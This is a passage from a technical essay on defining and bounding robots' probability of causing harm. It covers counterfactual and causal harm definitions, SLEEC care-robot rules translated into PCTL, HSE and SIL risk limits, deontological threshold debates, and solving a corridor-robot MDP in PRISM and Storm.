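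In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) turn the definition into a number by subtracting the actual utility from the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take being cured as the default. By this measure, treatment 1 does cause harm, because 80% of the patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, so its harm is 0.2.

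### The dispute over the default

Both groups agree that treatment 1 is the less harmful one. They disagree about what to compare it with.

Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which would make neglect preferable to treatment 2. They also consider a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe reaction. Following the guidelines is the obvious default action, so the formula gives a harm of 0 even though the drug hurt the patient.

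Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, like the control group in a trial, and that using it doesn't imply moral approval. The drug should be compared with no drug to judge whether it hurt the patient, and a doctor's neglect should be compared with standard care to judge whether it did harm. They also offer a counterexample to the causal definition. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides against a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries to help, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The causal definition allows one to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting a rescue that could not have succeeded.

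The reply about baselines is convincing for a researcher who can ask several questions about the same event, but less helpful to someone who has to write one requirement for a robot, because the choice of baseline can decide whether the robot passes. The causal definition has the same weakness, because someone must choose the default utility.

Its verdict can also depend on which actions the model contains. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the model changes the verdict to strict harm. A modeller who leaves an action out of an MDP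 can therefore change the verdict without noticing.

### What a checker can compute instead

An MDP does not contain enough information for either definition. It gives the probability of a collision if the robot passes and if it waits, but not whether the person hit in one case would also have been hit in the other. Outcome data do not settle this either, because each encounter shows the result of only one choice. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) face this problem in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they estimate how often a decision leaves an individual worse off than a baseline would have. Their estimate depends on the correlation between the two outcomes, which cannot be estimated from data, so they recommend trying a range of plausible values.

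The death rate is 0.2 with either treatment and 0.5 without. Given only these rates, the share of patients who die because of the treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Treatment 1 is at the bottom of this range and treatment 2 is in the middle, only because they work differently.

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, add the missing information as an assumption. They extend a PCTL-like logic with an operator for the probability that a formula would have had if the policy had changed a given number of steps ago. To evaluate it, they rewrite each random transition as a fixed function of hidden noise, then replay an observed run with the same noise and a different policy. Under their function, an observed outcome stays the same in the replay unless the new policy makes some other outcome relatively more likely. This property is plausible,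 but other functions fit the same MDP and give different answers, and Kazemi and Paoletti point out that counterfactuals in an MDP have no unique value.

A simpler measure that needs no such assumption is the policy's probability of harm minus the lowest achievable one. The engineer computes `P=? [ F "collision" ]` for the fixed policy and subtracts `Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]`, computed for the model with the robot's choices left open. This excess harm is 0.02 − 0.00083, or about 0.0192, for passing at once and 0 for always waiting.

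Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected counterfactual benefit minus expected counterfactual harm. If the safest policy is the default and only the harm state affects utility, the excess therefore equals counterfactual harm minus counterfactual benefit. Counterfactual harm must then lie between the excess and the policy's probability of harm. For the robot that passes at once, these limits are 0.0192 and 0.02, whatever the correlation. The limits differ by Pmin, so the excess approximates counterfactual harm well when a nearly harmless policy exists.

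It works badly when every option is dangerous, as with the treatments:

| Choice | Deaths | Counterfactual harm (default: no treatment) | Causal harm (default: cured) | Excess over the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The 0.46 extends the causal calculation to untreated patients, 92% of whose deaths at least one treatment would have prevented.)

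Excess harm is 0 for both treatments, because it offsets the patients treatment 2 kills with those it saves. Medical statisticians disagree about whether harms and benefits should cancel out this way. According to Beckers and colleagues, Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more than an equal benefit. Using excess harm therefore means accepting Dawid and Senn's position.

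The stand-in also attributes harm to an agent for any choice short of the best. A bystander with no duty to the patient has an excess of 0.3 for not treating them, although this is not harm under the counterfactual definition with "no treatment" as the default. The stand-in can also miss harm when the victims would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone. The refugees die under every policy, so the excess is 0, even though the drone killed them. This is harm under the causal definition. It is not harm under the basic counterfactual definition, though Richens and colleagues have a version that ignores the effect of the agent's action on what others do.

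For most robots, it makes sense to report both the total probability of harm and the excess. A high total with a low excess means that the situation is dangerous and that no policy using the actions in the model would be much safer.

### Rules with "unless"

The requirements so far each began as a sentence an engineer had in mind. For a care robot, lawyers, nurses and the people it looks after also have a say, and they rarely think in probabilities. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to draw SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules from such a group. The group starts from broad principles such as dignity or autonomy, links them to things the robot can do, writes preliminary rules, looks for concerns and conflicts, and refines the rules by adding exceptions, or "defeaters".

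In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) turn an ethical norm into a rule for a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. The robot cannot measure respect for autonomy, so they use a proxy the robot can detect, such as whether the person assents to a call for help. The rule is that when the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

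"Unless" is harder to formalise than it looks. In a rule quoted in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Earlier formalisations read "unless" as an inclusive "or". But "the curtains open or the user is undressed" is also true when both are the case, so it doesn't forbid what the exception is there to prevent, and chains of exceptions lead to logical inconsistencies. In the rule language of Calinescu and colleagues, the last exception that applies wins. The curtain rule then becomes three cases without any "unless":

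- If the user is highly distressed, open the curtains.
- If the user is undressed and not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- Otherwise, open them.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a general "normalised" form of SLEEC that similarly removes exceptions by moving them into the rules' conditions.

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) defines the rules exactly in tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact over time. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues chose tock-CSP over temporal logic because it lets them check the rules against each other as well as check whether the robot follows them. In tock-CSP a robot either complies or doesn't, so a probabilistic version needs further decisions.

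### From a rule to a probabilistic formula

The rule about a person on the floor can be translated in four steps.

1. Remove the "unless". This leaves one rule for people who assent and one for people who do not.
2. Choose the length of a step. With 30 seconds per step, four minutes is 8 steps.
3. Turn events into labels. "Fall" marks the state just after the robot detects a person on the floor, "assent" marks states in which the person agrees to a call, and "call" marks the state just after the robot calls.
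4. Add a probability to each deadline, here 0.99 for making a wanted call and 0.01 for making an unwanted one.

The result is a pair of formulas:

```
P>=1 [ G ( "fall" & "assent"  => P>=0.99 [ F<=8 "call" ] ) ]
P>=1 [ G ( "fall" & !"assent" => P<=0.01 [ F<=8 "call" ] ) ]
```

G means "always" and => means "implies". The outer P and G apply the rule to every fall in the run, and the inner P measures time from each fall. The 0.99 therefore applies to each fall separately. If failures are independent, a robot that only just meets this requirement has a nearly 10% chance of missing at least one call over ten falls. Limiting the chance of a missed call over the robot's whole service life requires a different formula.

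This translation changes several parts of the rule. It adds probabilities, which the stakeholders never gave, and the next section discusses where such numbers come from.

The trigger "fall" means that the robot detected a fall, so a robot with a broken camera satisfies both formulas. The engineer can attach the label to the actual fall instead, so that missed detections count as failures. If the camera then misses 5% of falls, no control software can reach a probability of 0.99. Assent has the same problem, because the robot infers it from speech that it may mishear.

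The proxy causes a worse error because an unconscious person does not assent either. The rule as written therefore forbids the robot to call for help for four minutes, when the person may need it most. The formula has the same flaw, so a robot that leaves an unconscious person lying there will satisfy it. A better rule would distinguish refusal from silence, which requires a label with three values and a sensor that can detect the difference.

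The formula also omits exceptions that nobody thought of. Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle "is never mechanical, always involves judgement", and they rely on the empathy of the people who write the rules rather than expecting to build empathy into the robot. Another rule for the same robot requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call within two minutes but must not call for another three. Calinescu and colleagues describe how a model checker detects this conflict, and suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves time to report the fire.

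A probabilistic model could also estimate how often the conflict arises, and the group might then dismiss the conflict as too rare to matter. But a model that treats falls and fires as independent would make the conflict look much rarer than it is, because smoke makes people collapse.

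## Setting the bound on the probability of harm

The bound of 0.01 in the formulas so far was invented. For a real robot, somebody has to justify the bound, and the four usual sources are safety standards, official risk limits, the record of humans who do the same job, and the agreement of the people at risk. These sources give figures in different units, such as failures per hour or deaths per person per year. An engineer who copies one into a formula about deliveries without converting it can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

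### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that stop a train automatically or shut down a chemical plant. Under this standard each safety function, for example "brake when a person is in the way", gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Level 4 allows the fewest failures. The bands, which Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces, depend on how often the function has to act:

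| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year, as with a smoke alarm at home. A corridor robot brakes for people many times a day, so the hourly column applies to its brake. Model checkers can check bounds from either column. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, analysts who need a failure rate more often use a continuous-time Markov chain, in which events happen at random moments instead of in steps.

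Engineers derive a SIL from a limit on harm, the tolerable rate of accidents. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the calculation for low demand: the probability of failure on demand must be the tolerable accident rate divided by the rate of demands. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable and that an emergency brake has to act once every two years. Its probability of failure on demand must then be 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, which is SIL 3. If the brake has to act only once in 20 years, 0.002 is enough to meet the same limit on accidents, which is SIL 2.

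SILs also cover only part of what can go wrong. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its required safety functions under the stated conditions and within a stated period. A robot that squeezes past people will hit some of them even when its sensors and brakes work as designed, because a person steps the wrong way. The 0.02 in the corridor example could come entirely from such collisions, and a SIL 4 brake would not make squeezing past acceptable. Robot studies sometimes derive a SIL from a model checker's results. For example, *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) equates a tenfold reduction in risk with SIL 1.

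### Official limits on the risk of death

The tolerable accident rate has to come from somewhere too. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, published its figures in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* states them as one person's chance of being killed in one year:

- **1 in 1,000** is the most that is tolerable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups.
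- **1 in 10,000** is the most for the public, where an activity exposes them to danger "in the wider interest of society".
- **1 in a million** is the level below which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike.

A risk between the upper and lower figures is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A formula such as `P<=0.0001 [ F "death" ]`, checked on a model of one person's year, therefore tests only whether the risk is within the upper limit. It does not test whether a safer policy was reasonably practicable. A good starting point for assessing that is how far the robot's probability of harm exceeds the minimum probability of harm.

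HSE stresses that the figures are guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 389,000 in services. An office robot that killed just under 1 in 1,000 workers a year would meet the limit but cause public outrage.

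An average can also hide high risks to some people. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still enforced gas safety rules firmly because some landlords skipped safety checks, and their tenants faced a much higher risk than average.

HSE has a separate limit for groups. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure is based on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. It would be even less appropriate for a robot that can hurt one person at a time.

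The hourly SIL figures and the yearly HSE figures are easy to mix up. A brake at the upper end of SIL 2 fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. If it runs for 2,000 hours a year, it has an average of 0.002 dangerous failures a year, which is 20 times HSE's upper limit for the public. Whether the robot breaks the limit depends on how often a failure kills somebody and how the failures are spread among people.

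### Comparison with a human, and agreement

A third source is the record of people who do the same task. Suppose that hospital porters with trolleys bump into someone once in 500 deliveries, a probability of 0.002 per delivery. The corridor robot does better than the porters if it always waits (0.00083) and worse if it waits once and then squeezes past (0.0085).

This bound is easy to explain, but it applies to each delivery, and a robot may change the number of deliveries. If ten porter runs a day become 30 robot runs because robots are cheap, the expected number of collisions rises from 0.02 to 0.025 a day, although each run is safer. The porters' record may also leave out harmless bumps that the robot's sensors would log. The porters may be late less often too, which a comparison of collisions alone would miss.

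Injury statistics are a poor way to make the comparison. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which adds five cases, too few to distinguish from chance. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more, so for a common cause of death an added lifetime risk of up to 0.01 can go unnoticed. A robot that caused a few extra falls on a ward where many patients fall anyway would look as safe as the porters it replaced. It would be better to count what happens in the encounters.

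HSE's limit for workers began as a comparison of this kind. Risktec, a risk consultancy, reports that HSE first used 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the risk that high-risk groups already ran. That shows that people had put up with such a risk, but not that they agreed to it or should have had to bear it.

Agreement is the fourth source for the bound. HSE's work on tolerable risk began with an inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", according to HSE's original document on nuclear power stations. But the public at large may not be the people at risk. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, points out that people put at risk, particularly those who get nothing out of the activity, may judge precautions differently from those who create the risk.

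*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) first sorts the people concerned into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. In the corridor, the person in the way is exposed, the patient waiting for the medicine benefits, and the hospital decides. An agreement between the hospital and its patients would leave out a visitor who gets hit.

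An agreed figure also applies only to the unit people had in mind when they agreed to it. A patient who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision during a hospital stay has not accepted that chance for each delivery.

### What goes wrong when the unit is wrong

The robot that waits once and then passes has a collision probability of 0.0085 per delivery, so it meets a bound of 0.01 per delivery. If it makes 20 deliveries a day and they are independent, the probability of at least one collision in a day is

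1 − (1 − 0.0085)²⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about one day in six. Anyone who had read the 0.01 as a daily figure would be badly misled. For 20 deliveries to stay within 0.01 in total, each could have a probability of only about 0.0005. No policy in the corridor model achieves this, since even always waiting gives 0.00083 per delivery and 0.017 per day.

For small probabilities, the total is close to the number of tasks times the probability per task, so one can usually multiply to find the total or divide to find the probability per task. This shortcut fails when the total is large. For example, 200 deliveries at 0.0085 each would give 1.7, which could be an expected number of collisions but not a probability.

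The figure "one in a million" has the same ambiguity. Open University teaching material mentions both a risk per year and a risk over a hypothetical 70-year lifetime. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 70 in a million over that lifetime.

Who is exposed also matters. If the robot meets 20 different people, each has a 0.0085 risk of being hit, and the chance that at least one of them is hit is 0.16. If it meets the same person 20 times, that person's risk is 0.16.

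Repeated exposure can also break the assumption of independence. In the more detailed corridor model, half the people wear headphones. Waiting once and then passing hits a person with headphones with probability 0.0313 and an attentive person with probability 0.0009. Compare 20 encounters with 20 random people and 20 encounters with one random person who either always or never wears headphones:

| | 20 different people | The same person each time |
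|---|---|---|
| Expected number of collisions | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Probability of at least one collision | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| That person's risk, if attentive | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
| That person's risk, if wearing headphones | 0.0313 | 0.47 |

The probability of at least one collision is slightly lower when the robot keeps meeting the same person, because the collisions cluster. A requirement on that probability alone would therefore favour the arrangement in which one person has a 47% chance of being hit.

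### From a yearly limit to a bound per encounter

Suppose a hospital wants the corridor robot to stay within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. Converting that limit into a bound on the probability of harm takes four steps. All the inputs here except the limit are invented.

1. **Take the robot's share.** As Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain, individual risk is the sum of all the hazards a person faces, so a single hazard may use up only part of the limit. If the robot gets a tenth, its limit is 1 in 100,000 a year.
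2. **Convert deaths into collisions.** If 1 collision in 10,000 is fatal, a person may be hit 0.00001/0.0001 = 0.1 times a year.
3. **Count that person's encounters with the robot.** A visitor may have one a year and a long-stay patient 500.
4. **Divide.** The bound is 0.1 per encounter for the visitor and 0.0002 for the patient.

The bound per encounter is L × s / (q × n), where L is the yearly limit, s is the robot's share of it, q is the probability that a collision is fatal, and n is the number of encounters per year.

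Under the same official limit, the robot may push past the visitor at once, because the collision probability of 0.02 is below the visitor's bound of 0.1. No policy in the model meets the patient's bound of 0.0002, not even always waiting. If the robot cannot tell the visitor from the patient, the stricter bound has to apply to everyone. The hospital could send the robot past the patient less often, because always waiting meets the bound for up to 120 encounters a year.

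The result depends on the guess that 1 collision in 10,000 is fatal. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, because many people in the corridor are frail, every bound becomes ten times stricter. Non-fatal injuries also need a separate bound, because HSE's figures cover only deaths. Under those figures, the robot could hit each person once every ten years, and a broken hip would not count unless it proved fatal.

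The number of people at risk does not appear in the formula. Stanley and colleagues say analysts commonly make the mistake of assuming that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. A limit on individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed, whereas a group limit becomes stricter as the number of deaths grows. The two kinds of limit can give very different results, since an event that kills one person and an event that kills more than 100 can carry the same individual risk.

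### Can a duty be a threshold?

All these figures are based on the assumption that a small enough chance of hurting someone is permissible. Many people think no benefit can override the duty not to harm the innocent, and it is not obvious how a bound on probability could express such a duty.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three options for an absolute ban on some kind of act. The first is to apply the ban whenever there is any chance that an act is of that kind. Almost every act would then be wrong, since any act might, for example, break a forgotten promise. In the corridor, this is the formula `P<=0 [ F "collision" ]`, which every policy fails. The second is to apply the ban only when an act is certain to be of that kind. Hardly anything is certain, so the ban would almost never apply, and the robot could push past everyone. The remaining option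 is to apply the ban when the probability that an act is of that kind exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1.

One objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be permissible and a 28% chance forbidden. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* states that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a threshold, and that one which ignores an act's benefits is implausible anyway.

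An arbitrary limit is a smaller problem for a public rule than for a moral duty. RoSPA's examples of safety limits include a minimum tread of 1.6 mm for car tyres. A checkable rule needs some figure, and any figure in a sensible range will do, even though nobody believes that driving becomes wrong at 1.59 mm. A robot's bound can have the same status, as long as nobody presents it as the point where harm begins to matter.

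The other objection is harder to answer. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Each group can be saved only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person who is unaware of the danger, and nobody knows which of these each skier is. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just below the threshold, one may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so one may not shoot both.

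Huemer makes the same point about courts in a blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. With a threshold of 5%, a court may punish two defendants who each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The chance that it punishes at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which exceeds the threshold. Similarly, the corridor robot's probability of harm is 0.0085 for one delivery, which is within the bound of 0.01, but 0.017 for two.

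### What the bound applies to

In a model checker the problem takes the form of a choice about what the 0.01 limits. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries and meets five people four times each, with collisions independent:

| What the bound of 0.01 limits | Wait once, then pass | Always wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 0.02 (fail) | 0.001 (pass) |
| Each delivery | 0.0085 (pass) | 0.0008 (pass) |
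| Each person, over all 20 deliveries | 0.034 (fail) | 0.0033 (pass) |
| The group, over all 20 deliveries | 0.16 (fail) | 0.017 (fail) |

For a fixed policy, the requirement on each action is

```
P>=1 [ G ( !"collision" => P<=0.01 [ X "collision" ] ) ]
```

which means that wherever the robot may find itself, its next action causes a collision with probability at most 0.01. The robot that waits once fails because it squeezes past whenever the person has not moved. Judged from the start of the delivery it passes, because it often doesn't need to squeeze past.

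The other three rows use the plain form `P<=0.01 [ F ... ]`. For the per-delivery bound, the model covers one delivery. For the per-person bound, it covers all 20 deliveries, and each person has a separate label and formula, such as `P<=0.01 [ F "hit_person_3" ]`. For the group bound, the label "collision" covers everybody.

A bound on each action is the easiest to evade. If the engineer models "pass" as three short moves, each with a collision probability of 0.0067, every move meets the bound, but the robot behaves as before and its total collision probability is still 0.02.

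### Replies to the two skiers

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, keep the threshold but base the duty on what each individual is entitled to object to, which they argue removes the contradiction. Each skier can object only to the risk to himself, and shooting the second skier does not increase the risk that the first dies innocent. On this view, the bound applies to each person separately. It should also cover all of that person's encounters with the robot, because someone whom the robot has endangered 20 times can object to the combined risk of 0.16.

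Bounding each person's risk separately has the drawback of ignoring how many people are exposed. If a fleet of robots exposes each of 1,000 people to an independent 0.01 risk of harm, nobody's risk exceeds the threshold, but the probability that at least one person gets hurt is 0.99996.

Tarsney defends a different reply, which is to judge each choice separately and not judge combinations of choices. One may then shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but there is no further verdict on shooting both. This corresponds to the bound on each action and has the same weakness, since the verdict depends on what counts as one choice. Tarsney suggests that a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices if he could also have shot either one alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and shooting is forbidden because its risk is above the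 threshold. Tarsney concedes that this difference is extremely counterintuitive.

The concession matters for robots because a company makes a single choice when it installs the same policy in every robot, even though a robot in a corridor then makes thousands of separate choices. The company cannot pick out the encounters that will go well. If we judge the policy as the company's choice, we have to consider all the encounters together, so Tarsney's view appears to lead to a bound on the risk to the group after all. Aboodi and colleagues would still judge the policy by the risk to each person.

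Tarsney also shows how to derive a threshold instead of picking one. Suppose you have a ticket for a match this afternoon but vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house then. Assume that keeping a promise is better than anything else at stake, and that breaking one is worse than anything else at stake. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Helping dominates going to the match exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 0.5. The match is then ruled out, and we don't need to know how much worse a broken promise is.

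A threshold of 0.5 is useless for a robot among people, because it would allow a 49% risk of hitting someone. Tarsney treats this threshold as the minimum caution required of someone who believes in absolute duties, and leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds. The bound of 0.01 would have to be justified on those other grounds.

Another option is to forbid only intended harm. Huemer discusses this use of the doctrine of double effect. In the case he discusses, a pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he can know that he does not intend to kill them, which makes a zero-tolerance ban workable. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. This doubt is less serious for a robot with an explicit plan, because an engineer can label the actions whose purpose is to hit someone and require `P<=0 [ F "deliberate_hit" ]`. The rescue robot that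 bumped into people to keep them out of a hole would violate this requirement. The corridor robot would satisfy it however often it hit people by accident, so accidental collisions would still need a bound.

Finally, one can abandon absolute duties and weigh the chance of harm against the benefits. Tarsney attributes this type of approach to Seth Lazar, and objects that it loses most of what distinguishes duties from a calculation of good and bad results. In the model, this approach replaces the bound with utilities.

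A bound over a long period raises a fairness problem. Tarsney finds it implausible that one agent may take a risk that another may not merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". A daily bound gives a robot such a budget, and a program that computes the robot's policy can use it unevenly. With a bound of 0.04 on the day's collisions, the robot may push past one person at once and wait for the other 19, because the total is 0.035. More than half the day's risk then falls on one person. The remedy is to add a bound for each person, much as HSE has limits for individuals alongside its limit for major accidents.

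### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

Hansson doubts that any figure alone can settle the matter. In lecture slides from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, he calls it a myth that decisions about risk should weigh total risks against total benefits, because the risks may fall on some people and the benefits go to others. He starts instead from everyone's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that good enough reasons can override. The right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

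The risks of road traffic can be defended on the grounds that each driver endangers other people, accepts danger from them, and gains from being able to drive. A factory that poisons a village to supply customers elsewhere cannot be defended in this way, even if its total benefits are larger.

The engineer therefore has to compare each person's prospects with and without the robot, as well as set a bound for each person. Suppose a patient meets a robot that always waits 100 times a year and needs urgent medicine once. The patient's yearly chance of a collision is about 0.08. The robot is late with probability 0.17. If porters would be late with probability 0.30 (another invented figure), the robot exposes the patient to possible collisions but makes late medicine less likely. The patient may be better off overall, depending on how bad each outcome is. A visitor who walks through once has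 a collision risk of only 0.00083 but gets no benefit from the robot.

On a strict reading, the visitor's exposure is unjustified, even though the risk is a hundredth of the patient's. One could reply that the visitor may be a patient next year and benefit from the robot then. But the more broadly one defines the system, the easier it is to find some benefit for everybody, and the condition could end up excluding nothing. Applying Hansson's test therefore requires deciding who belongs to the system, and a hospital that decides this alone is judging its own conduct.

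The demand for fairness is more definite. Under the policy of waiting once and then passing, a person who cannot hear the robot runs about 35 times the risk of an attentive person. A deaf patient, unlike someone wearing headphones, cannot choose to hear the robot, and would have good reason to reject a system that relies on hearing when a flashing light might have worked as well. Citing the average risk of 0.0161 per encounter, or any bound on that average, would not answer this patient's objection.

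## Computing the probability of harm and trusting the number

A model checker turns the model into a set of equations, one for each state, and solves them. For the corridor example, this takes a few lines of algebra. Larger models need a program that approximates the solution in many small steps. The most common method can stop too early and report half the true risk without warning.

### Solving the corridor example

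In the PRISM language, the example takes twelve lines:

```
mdp
module corridor
  // 0 blocked, 1 clear, 2 collision, 3 delivered, 4 too late
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [pass] s=0 -> 0.02:(s'=2) + 0.98:(s'=3);
  [wait] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.4:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=4);
  [go]   s=1 -> 0.001:(s'=2) + 0.999:(s'=3);
  [stop] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "collision" = s=2;
label "delivered" = s=3;
label "too_late" = s=4;
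```

The variable `s` holds the current state, and `s'=2` means that the next state is 2. Each command begins with its action in square brackets, and `stop` keeps the model in its end states. The following command runs the file through Storm:

```
storm --prism corridor.prism --prop 'Pmax=? [ F "collision" ]'
```

The answer is 0.02, and with `Pmin` it is 0.00083. Storm's user guide shows that a query beginning with a plain `P=?` produces an error message on an MDP, because the engineer has to choose between the highest and the lowest value. The `--exact` flag makes Storm calculate with fractions, so it returns 1/1200 instead of 0.00083.

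Each fixed policy can also be solved by hand. A robot that always passes has a collision probability of 0.02 and is never late. For a robot that always waits, let x be the probability of a collision from the "blocked" state. One wait clears the corridor with probability 0.5, after which the collision probability is 0.001. With probability 0.4 the corridor stays blocked, and the robot is back where it started, with collision probability x. So

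x = 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.4x = 0.0005 + 0.4x

which gives x = 0.0005/0.6, or about 0.00083. The probability y of being too late satisfies y = 0.1 + 0.4y, so it is about 0.167. A robot that waits once and then passes has a collision probability of 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0085, and it is late with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Collision | Too late | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
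| Wait once, then pass | 0.0085 | 0.1 | 0.8915 |
| Always wait | 0.00083 | 0.167 | 0.8325 |

To check the first or last policy with a program, the engineer deletes the `wait` line or the `pass` line. The middle policy needs a second variable that records whether the robot has already waited.

### The equations for Pmax and Pmin

If the choices stay open, the equations have to cover every policy at once. For Pmax, let x(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching a harm state from state s. Then

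- x(s) = 1 if s is a harm state,
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can reach a harm state from s,
- otherwise x(s) is the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For Pmin, the maximum becomes a minimum, and x(s) = 0 wherever some policy is certain to avoid harm. In the "blocked" state of the corridor, the equation for Pmax is x = max(0.02, 0.0005 + 0.4x), which gives x = 0.02. The equation for Pmin is x = min(0.02, 0.0005 + 0.4x), which gives x = 0.00083.

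According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, some policy without memory or random choices always attains each of these extremes. The robot that waits once needs memory, so it falls between the other two.

Without the second line of the list, the equations would have more than one solution. A delivered robot stays delivered for ever, so its equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies. The correct probabilities are the smallest numbers that satisfy all the equations.

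Even with the harmless states fixed at 0, the equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot has a further action, "hold", that keeps it in the "blocked" state with certainty. The equation for Pmax becomes x = max(0.02, 0.0005 + 0.4x, x), and every number from 0.02 to 1 satisfies it. Holding cannot hurt anyone, so the right answer is still 0.02. A set of states in which some policy can stay forever is called an end component, and several of the methods below must first merge each end component into a single state.

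### Three ways to solve the equations

**Value iteration** starts with a value of 1 for the harm states and 0 for all others. Each round puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equations and uses the results as the new values. For Pmin in the corridor, the value of the "blocked" state after each of the first five rounds is 0, 0.0005, 0.0007, 0.00078 and 0.000812. After k rounds, the value is the lowest achievable probability of a collision within k steps. Each increase is 0.4 times the previous one, so the value quickly approaches 0.00083.

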